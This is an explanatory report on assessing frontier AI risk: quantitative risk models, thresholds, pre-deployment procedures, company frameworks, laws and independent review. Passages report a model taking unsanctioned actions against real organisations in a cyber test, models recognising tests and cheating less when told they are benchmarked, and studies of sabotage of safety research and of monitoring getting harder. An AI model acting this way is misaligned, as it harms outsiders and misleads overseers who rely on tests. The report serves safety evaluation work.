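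A *fault tree* runs backward from a failure to its possible causes. The confirmation step might miss a deletion because the user approves it without reading (say 10% of the time) or because a script bypasses the step (44%). Either cause is enough, so the combined chance is 0.10 + 0.44 − (0.10 × 0.44), or about 50%. The subtraction is needed because adding the two chances counts cases with both causes twice. If a harm requires two failures together, the assessor multiplies their probabilities instead.

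If nobody has data for a step, experts have to estimate it. One structured method is the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The group then discusses its reasons, and everyone estimates again in private. This lets people correct misunderstandings without having to agree with the most senior person in the room.

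*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) combines these methods in a spreadsheet for AI developers and evaluators. The assessor works through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and traces how each could lead to harm. For each path to harm, the assessor chooses a severity band and a likelihood band and records the evidence and assumptions. The bands often span a factor of ten, because an exact probability for something unprecedented would be falsely precise. In the simplest case, the likelihood is the chance that the capability exists, times the chance that someone then misuses it, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. If those chances were 50%, 10% and 2%, for example, the likelihood would be one in a thousand.

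This approach suits AI less well than it suits reactors, because a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and a model may cause harm in a way that nobody drew on the tree. When assessors disagree, Wisakanto and colleagues have them compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate. That is sensible for deciding whether a risk is tolerable but less useful for ranking, since a risk can move up the list just because its assessors disagreed more. The spreadsheet was still an early version in its first user tests when the paper appeared, so it is too soon to know whether it improves decisions.

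### Putting numbers on AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI, the research group behind Campos and colleagues' framework, has published estimates of AI risk in dollars. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. One is ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals steal and encrypt a firm's data and demand payment. The researchers first estimate the damage without AI. They assume that ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, that 6.4% of attacks succeed, and that each success does about $0.8 million in damage, which comes to $102 million a year.

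The 6.4% is the product of the estimated chances of success at nine steps, including getting into the network (60%), running malicious code (50%) and encrypting the data (80%). Each estimate assumes that the previous step succeeded. Each step has at least an even chance, but the attacker has to complete all nine. If AI raised the chance of every step by a tenth, the whole attack would succeed more than twice as often. This increase is easy to miss when assessors look at one capability at a time.

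Next, the researchers asked how each number would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for the ransomware scenario. That exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. A computer then drew values from the estimated ranges again and again and multiplied them, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation, to produce a spread of possible totals. The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario, with these results:

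| AI available to attackers | Most likely damage per year | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |
| Models that solve all the chosen benchmark tasks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. The $103 million also can't be compared directly with the $102 million estimated without AI, because the lower figure multiplies single best guesses, while the higher one is the most likely value in a skewed distribution with a much higher average. Comparing averages, the researchers found that late-2025 AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. They attribute the two decreases partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and gave narrower ranges than the baseline had.

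The human experts expected much larger increases in ransomware damage than the simulated experts did, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The estimates for the eight scenarios that rely on simulated experts may therefore be too low. However, the models also assume that defences don't improve and that attackers can get past the AI developer's safeguards, which pushes the estimates up. Murray and colleagues haven't yet checked their results against real incidents. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but consider the models useful for comparing risks and setting priorities.

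In the comments on SaferAI's summary, a critic questioned whether breaking an attack into steps helps at all. If attacks become more profitable, criminals will attempt many more of them, and victims will spend more on defence. An expert asked directly about total damage can allow for both changes, but a model that treats its factors as independent can't. The critic added that if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, the model's result won't reflect their disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that they may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It hopes to use both methods and compare them, which seems best because a large gap between the two answers would show that the steps leave out something important.

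GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses a simpler model. It estimates how the risk would change if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write the rare kind of exploit that spreads between computers without anyone clicking on anything. In a pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 roughly tripled under that assumption. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, but the result gives a developer a specific capability to test for and an idea of how much damage it could cause.

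### Capability thresholds as stand-ins for risk

Safety frameworks mostly depend on what a model can do. Every policy that METR studied in 2024 used capability thresholds. A *risk threshold* would instead limit the chance of a given amount of harm, for example to 1% per year for damage above $1 billion.

The case against relying on capabilities is that they are only the source of a risk. A model available to anybody can be much more dangerous than an equally capable one available only to vetted hospitals. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues object that capability tests often miss how attackers behave, whom they target and how the harm comes about. A developer that never estimates harm also can't tell whether its safeguards reduce it enough. Capability thresholds can also be vague. One of OpenAI's depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance"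 with known biological or chemical threats, and a company under pressure can decide that the help wasn't meaningful. For hacking, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that companies' thresholds have converged on similar capabilities but generally lack explicit probabilities.

The main argument for capability thresholds is that testers can check them. If a risk threshold were set at $500 million a year, the ransomware model's most likely figure of $103 million would be well below it, but its 95th percentile of $1.75 billion would be far above it. A company that wanted to release its AI model would quote the lower figure. A usable risk threshold therefore has to specify both the limit on harm and how confident the developer must be that the harm stays below it.

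Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung examined this choice in 2024. Ziosi and colleagues cite them among researchers who criticise capability thresholds for neglecting context but also suggest using risk estimates to set those thresholds better. This middle position is the most convincing, and the paired indicators that Campos and colleagues propose are one way to apply it. Outsiders can challenge the reasoning that links the tolerance to the tests if it is written down.

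In 2026, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Any company that did so now would depend on estimates like SaferAI's, which their own authors don't consider ready for such decisions. Capability thresholds also do little to address harms that performance tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

Developers can also weaken either kind of threshold through their choice of baseline. Many measure *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds compared with something else, such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. If each release adds 10% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk.

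### Who may accept the remaining risk

A risk owner can reasonably accept a residual risk when the estimate falls within a tolerance that someone else has set. If owners set their own tolerances, they can make any risk acceptable by raising the limit.

Campos and colleagues regard tolerance as the level of risk that society is willing to bear, so in principle regulators should set it through a democratic process. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, equivalent to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. In British nuclear power, a yearly risk of death per plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

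Where no regulator has set a limit on AI risk, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their own, consult the public and justify any major departure from the norms of other industries. They also recommend that the board oversee senior managers' decisions about risk and that a separate audit function be free to challenge them. An owner who finds a risk above the limit then couldn't accept it alone and would have to reduce it or pass it upwards. Even the board's acceptance is questionable when the harm would fall on outsiders, who don't elect the board.

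When an owner accepts a risk, the register should state the conditions for that acceptance. Suppose the tolerance for the misuse in the earlier example is a 5% chance per year of at least one success. With the safeguard, the chance is 2%, so the owner may accept it. But at the same success rates, the chance passes 5% once attempts exceed about 510 a year. The owner should therefore write that the acceptance lapses at 500 attempts a year, and someone has to count the attempts so that the limit can be applied.

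The tolerance should also limit the largest losses separately from the average. A company with $300 million could absorb Risk A's expected loss of $20 million a year. But if the $1 billion loss happened and the damage was to other people, the company could pay for less than a third of it, and the victims would bear the rest.

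## Risk assessment before deployment

A pre-deployment risk assessment is a structured judgement, made before anyone puts a model to use, of what harm it could cause and whether the controls suffice. When an owner accepts a risk, they accept it for only one use of the model. An estimated 2% yearly chance of misuse may be right for customers who reach the model through a filter but badly wrong for engineers who run it without one. To know when an assessment is needed, a developer has to decide what counts as putting a model to use.

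### What counts as deployment

Deployment means making a model available for real work, whether to customers or to the developer's own staff. California's SB 53 defines it more narrowly as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company's own use is never deployment under SB 53, but the law does call for large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model extensively in-house.

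A test can have the same effects as a deployment. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. Anyone planning a test that can reach outside systems should assess its risks first, as they would before a release.

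Internal use is easy to overlook because nobody announces it. Anthropic's August risk report covers Model 2, a system "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that the company uses only internally, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If developers assessed models only before a planned release, Model 2 would never be assessed. Staff may also give a new model access to the company's code, its computers and the training of its successor. In early 2026, Anthropic for the first time set aside 24 hours to review a model's alignment before wide internal use, because it was concerned that the model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, could damage the company's own systems.

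*Limited release to partners* reduces the number of likely misusers, but it often comes with weaker safeguards because a security firm, for example, can't do its job with a model that refuses to discuss attacks. A stolen partner account could therefore be more useful to a criminal than many public ones. The assessor has to examine how the developer vets partners and how well the partners protect their access.

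With public access, anyone can try to get past the safeguards as often as they like, so the assessor needs an estimate of how many attempts to expect.

*Released weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the hardest to assess because the developer can't take them back. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers and retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer can't watch for misuse or fix flaws in other people's copies. In effect, the developer is releasing whatever dangerous abilities testers find with the safeguards off, and better tools may make the same weights more capable next year.

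Changing a model's prompt or tools can create new risks, as when a coding agent gains permission to delete files. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires new assessment work when a significant change, such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model, means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Companies edit prompts too often to repeat every test after each edit, so the developer can keep the results that the change doesn't affect and redo the rest. For the coding agent, this means new tests of the agent and of the step that confirms deletions, but not of the model's knowledge of chemistry.

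### The steps of an assessment

The team first chooses the scenarios in the risk register that apply to the deployment. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, one scenario might be that a moderately skilled criminal uses it to break into a hospital's booking system. The team should write down what that criminal would lack without the model. If the criminal would lack the skill to turn a known flaw into a working attack, quizzing the model on security terms won't measure the risk.

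The next step is *capability testing with the safeguards off*. Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer produce the same test result, but an attacker can get past a refusal. Testers therefore often use a "helpful-only" version of the model with reduced safety training, as Anthropic did when it measured how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign. Testers should also give the model good tools and many tries, since attackers can try repeatedly too. If the model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, one try will usually fail, but 20 independent tries have a 64% chance of at least one success.

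Assessors need to know the limits of a model's abilities, but tests mostly show what the model can do. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model was probably unable to automate research projects spanning several weeks, based on trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. That judgment may have been correct, but the evidence for it is weaker than a test the model fails.

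The team then *compares the results with the thresholds* in its safety framework. A result can be clearly below a threshold, clearly above it, or uncertain. Developers should treat an uncertain result as above the threshold, since otherwise they can stay below it by testing less. In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

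In *safeguard tests*, every filter is on and skilled people try to get through. The results depend heavily on who attacks and for how long. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way past the safeguards) in Opus 5.5, but how reassuring that is depends on how hard people looked. Anthropic also temporarily chose a wider safety margin while it worked to reduce false alarms. A filter with a wider margin catches more attackers, but it also blocks more biologists and security engineers doing legitimate work.

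To *judge the residual risk*, the team considers the capability, the safeguards and the expected number of attempts together for each scenario. It should write the result as an argument and mark the weakest step, so that a critic knows which step to challenge first. Two good test results can share a flaw. For example, if the same contractor wrote the capability tests and attacked the filter, both will miss any method the contractor doesn't know.

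The developer then chooses between a full release, a narrower one, stronger safeguards, a delay and stopping altogether. Whoever signs off should do so before the company announces a launch date, because afterwards a full release is much easier to choose than the other options.

A release also needs *conditions for monitoring*, meaning the signs that would show the decision was wrong and the response to each. For example, the developer could commit to restricting the feature within a day if attempts exceed the earlier limit of 500 a year. A general promise to "monitor for misuse" isn't enough. Developers who release model weights can do little at this step, so they need stronger evidence in the earlier ones.

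### How three companies order the steps

OpenAI's framework follows this sequence most closely. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has *High* capability in an area if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* capability if it could create unprecedented ones. Staff write one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, and an internal group reviews them before leaders decide. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development, so the finding about Astra mattered long before any release.

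One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that the rules on safeguards specify no level of assurance. This gap is serious because "sufficient" could mean that nobody got past the filter in an afternoon or that nobody did in six months. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards.

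Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on *critical capability levels*, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further mitigations. Google DeepMind looks for early warnings throughout a model's life and prepares its response before the model reaches a level. Once a model reaches one, the company must make a *safety case*, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before launching the model publicly. In September 2025 it extended this approach to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the current version merges misalignment and AI research into one area and calls for more protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The analysis also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

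Anthropic has moved furthest from judging releases one at a time. Its policy now centres on periodic risk reports, and when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it explains how the model changes the last report's analysis. Regular reports can cover internal models and the total risk from all models together, which an assessment of one release tends to miss. But the explanation published on release day relies on an analysis written months earlier, so it will be weak if that analysis was weak.

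| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| What prompts an assessment | The calendar, and each significantly more capable model | A planned deployment, or a major change to an existing one | Regular testing, and the launch of a model at a critical level |
| Order of the argument | Capabilities and safeguards together, in one risk report | Capabilities report, then safeguards report | Early warning, response plan, safety case |
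| Internal use | Risk reports cover the riskier internal models | Counts for agents that substantially advance the frontier, and for Critical capability | Counts for large-scale use of models with advanced research abilities |

All three leave the hardest step, deciding whether the residual risk is acceptable, to the judgement of people at the company. The three differ more in when those people make the decision than in how much discretion they have.

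### What the law requires before release

Three laws now require frontier developers to document at least part of this procedure.

| | EU AI Act, with its code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Who it covers | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers above $500 million in yearly revenue |
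| Main duty before release | Model report to the EU's AI Office | Published framework and a public report on each new model | Published framework |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must still show some other way that it meets its duties under the Act. A signatory's *model report* covers the model, the risk analysis, the mitigations and any reports from outside evaluators. It must also justify why the remaining risk is acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification, much like the register field for assumptions that would void an entry. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version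 and take up to 15 more business days to complete the full one.

In California, a large developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and these cover some models that are never released.

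New York's law closely follows California's. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

None of the three makes a developer wait for permission. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but usually only after it is on sale. The American penalties are also small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is roughly 0.001% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its stock market launch. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, enough to change a decision.

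Companies have begun writing separate documents for these laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and said that its Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its own policy. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under the law, so a promise made only in the voluntary document may be much harder to enforce.

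### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use it (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Because the model is the same, one set of capability tests could cover both deployments, but Anthropic needed to judge each version's safeguards separately.

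Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model. One task concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and the other concerned rare earths. Finishing in time without the model would have been impossible, according to 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths task. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

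No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what result would have changed that conclusion.

Without a figure fixed in advance, readers can't tell whether a feasibility score of 4 or 6 would have mattered. This matters because the estimated time saved nearly doubled between two models released seven weeks apart, and the argument that the model was below the threshold depended on its poor judgement. Participants also had trouble with the software around the model, which the company didn't necessarily count as a weakness of the model. With better software, the same model might have scored higher.

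The second disputed threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 describes the measure as a sustained doubling in the pace of development that is attributable to AI. The company decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz rejected this decision, because METR had estimated only days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. (As for the model itself, METR (2026) had tested an early snapshot in September and thought it a substantial step up on checkable tasks.)

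If an estimate is 1.9 but the true value could be 3, the estimate can't rule out 2. On 10 November, the day after the release, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Both statements can be true, since the threshold counts expected as well as observed acceleration. But people who read only the system card would have misunderstood the company's position relative to the threshold.

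Anthropic kept its rating of misalignment risk at low. It presented this as an update to the August risk report, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. The company's February report had rated the risk of sabotage even lower. Evidence for a low rating comes largely from a model's behavior in tests, and this evidence is less useful if the model detects that it is being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

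*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Before the release, AISI ran its own tests on a version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on AISI's findings.

If a model often considers that it may be in a test, its good behaviour there is much weaker evidence of how it will act in real use, even though it may not believe it is being tested, or may believe it and act as it would anywhere else. Suppose a tester sees no harmful actions in 1,000 runs, but in 960 of them the model writes that it may be in a test. If all 1,000 runs represent real use, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions is below 0.3%. If only the other 40 do, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%. Even those 40 may not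 be representative, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

Anthropic has also looked for cases where a model is aware of being tested but doesn't write this down. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model then scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The score was high enough to connect the two in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, the percentages are of limited use, because awareness of the test could have made the model's choices better or worse.

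To measure how a model's behaviour changes when it has a clue that it is being tested, a developer could run the same test with and without the clue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind, using a task that tempted Fable models to cheat. Adding one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, so the numbers shouldn't be given much weight.

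A model can also behave worse when it believes a situation isn't real, so developers can't assume that tests make models look better than they are. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI hacking incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people.

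Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Such behaviour shows that the model can act harmfully for reasons that might also arise in real use. A harmless run is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use if its reasoning mentions that it may be in a test.

More realistic tests help, but probably not for long. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used models as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still tell such scenarios from real use when asked. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings so that they can suppress its awareness of the test and see whether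 its behaviour changes. A developer can also get the best evidence by monitoring the model in real use, but that evidence comes too late for the first release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### Whether assessment should start before training

The procedure so far assumes a finished model, but assessment should start earlier because some of the harm can now occur before release. AISI argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several safety practices, especially because risks now emerge during development. Engineers may use early versions while training continues, and a thief could steal an unfinished model. Once OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, it had to consider safeguards during development,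 and a company that only starts designing those safeguards at that point is already late. Stopping also gets harder as spending grows, because an unfavorable assessment before the final training run only means abandoning a plan, while one afterwards may mean losing hundreds of millions of dollars.

One objection to forecasting a model's risks is that nobody yet knows what it will be able to do. Developers can predict fairly well how a larger model's average error will fall, but not which skills will appear. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists among the limitations of its analysis that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. The jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was much larger than between most releases, so a forecast based on the usual pace would have been too low. A reassuring forecast can also do damage, because people who have written "no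 serious help with weapons expected" will tend to read an ambiguous test result as confirming it.

Before training begins, a team can do the parts of the risk assessment that don't depend on the model's abilities, though it has good reason not to approve a release that early. It can write the scenarios, set the risk thresholds, build the tests, secure the computers and decide who may halt the run. The team is also better placed to do this work before it has results to protect. EU law already requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the developer may learn this before training ends.

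Developers have to test a model's abilities during training. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and at least every three months. The safe interval between tests depends on how quickly a model might improve and how long safeguards take to build. If a filter against biological misuse takes three months to build and a model can go from harmless to dangerous in six weeks of training, the developer has to start work on the filter before any test shows that it is needed.

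## How independent review differs from internal assessment

The developer's own staff do most of the work described so far. They may do it well, but outsiders can't easily tell whether an assessment was careful or just reached the conclusion that suited the company, because the same company produced the model, the evidence and the conclusion. An *independent review* is an assessment by people who did not build the system and whose pay, access and careers do not depend on the result. An *internal assessment* is done by the developer's employees, even if they work outside the product team.

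Few real reviews fully meet the first definition. A university researcher who has never taken a developer's money may still need its permission to test the next model, and could lose that permission by publishing an unwelcome result. Readers therefore need to know how independent a reviewer is, and in what respects. Older industries have had scales for rating independence for decades.

### Degrees of independence

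The simplest scale of independence comes from conformity assessment, the practice of checking products against requirements. Its standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC 17000, sorts assessors by their relation to the product. If the developer of a coding agent tests it, the assessment is *first-party*. If a hospital tests the agent before buying it, the assessment is *second-party*, because the hospital has a user's interest in the result. A *third-party* assessor is independent of the developer and has no interest as a user. This scale is coarse, because it puts the engineer who wrote the agent in the same class as the developer's internal auditor in another building. It also doesn't specify how much money a laboratory can take from a developer and still count as a third party.

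IEC 61508, a standard for electronic systems that keep machinery safe, defines three levels of independence. An *independent person* has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment but may work in the same department. An *independent department* is separate from the departments that did the work, and an *independent organisation* is also separate in its management and resources. The standard requires more independence as the possible harm grows. An independent person is enough if a failure could cause a minor injury, while a failure that could kill very many people requires an independent organisation. For harms between these two, the standard requires more independence if the design is novel or complex.

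IEC 61508 wasn't written for AI models, but by its logic a developer assessing the risk of biological weapons would need an independent organisation. The assessors might still come from inside the company, since the standard lets a large company use an internal organisation with its own management and resources.

IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, divides independence into three kinds. Reviewers have *technical* independence if they took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They have *managerial* independence if they choose what to examine and can report without the developers' approval. *Financial* independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls their budget, so nobody there can end an awkward inquiry by cutting its funding. A retired engineer whom the coding-agent team hires by the day has technical independence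 but probably lacks the other two kinds. IEEE 1012 uses "embedded" for its least independent arrangement, in which the developer's own staff check work alongside their colleagues, but AI companies now use the word for outsiders who work in their offices.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for regular assessments to involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. A company can therefore meet this provision without any outside review.

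The US government applies a similar rule to its own agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the website PolicyRisk listed as in force in May 2026. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must write an impact assessment, and someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system must review the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk.

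This reviewer meets only the "independent person" level on the IEC scale. The official can sign despite the reviewer's objections, but can't later deny having seen them. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive the review if it would increase risks or seriously impede the agency's work.

### Five questions about any reviewer

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that frontier developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. Developers also control access. It helps to ask about each power separately, because a reviewer can depend on the developer in some respects but not others. The table gives typical answers, though individual agreements vary.

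| Reviewer | Who chooses the reviewer? | Who pays? | Who sets the scope? | Who controls access? | Who decides on publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Developer | Developer | Developer's board or managers | Developer | Developer |
| Rival laboratory | Both companies | The rival | Mostly the rival | Developer | Both, by agreement |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | The institute, within an agreement | Developer, unless the law compels it | The institute, within an agreement |
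| Paid contractor | Developer | Developer | The contract | Developer | Often the developer |
| Embedded non-profit | Developer, by invitation | Donors or the developer | Negotiation | Developer | The non-profit, subject to redactions |

An *internal audit team* can be candid, especially if it reports to the board, but the company still controls the answers to all five questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that internal audit alone is too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

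A *rival laboratory* has the skills and computers to do the review, and the developer can't threaten its funding. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems. But a rival gains from embarrassing a competitor, and it may also go easy on a competitor that will test the rival's models next. Readers can't correct for these two pressures because they work in opposite directions. The developer also has good reason to keep trade secrets from a rival, which limits the depth of the review.

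A *government institute* such as AISI has its own budget and can choose its own tests. But it mostly depends on companies to give it access voluntarily, and they could stop inviting an institute that embarrassed them. The European Commission, however, can demand access to a general-purpose model under the AI Act. Governments can also have competing interests, such as attracting AI investment, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence.

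The terms for a *paid contractor* are usually secret, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from some of its contracts. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. It also reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. Under one excerpt, findings about an unreleased model are confidential, so a tester whose alarming findings led OpenAI to cancel a release would still need written permission to publish them. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, which is still a long delay for a warning about an AI model.

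The *embedded non-profit* is the newest arrangement. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, and Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Using Anthropic's offices and equipment is itself a small operational dependence, although the obvious alternative is to let the data leave the company's premises.

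OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, with access limited to agreed areas, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo is allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, including what it could not examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

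The developer controls access in all five rows, except where a government can compel it. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI before founding an institute for AI auditing, said companies were "figuring out the norms of this kind of thing on their own" (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Illinois has since passed a law requiring audits from 2028, but many of the terms are still open to negotiation.

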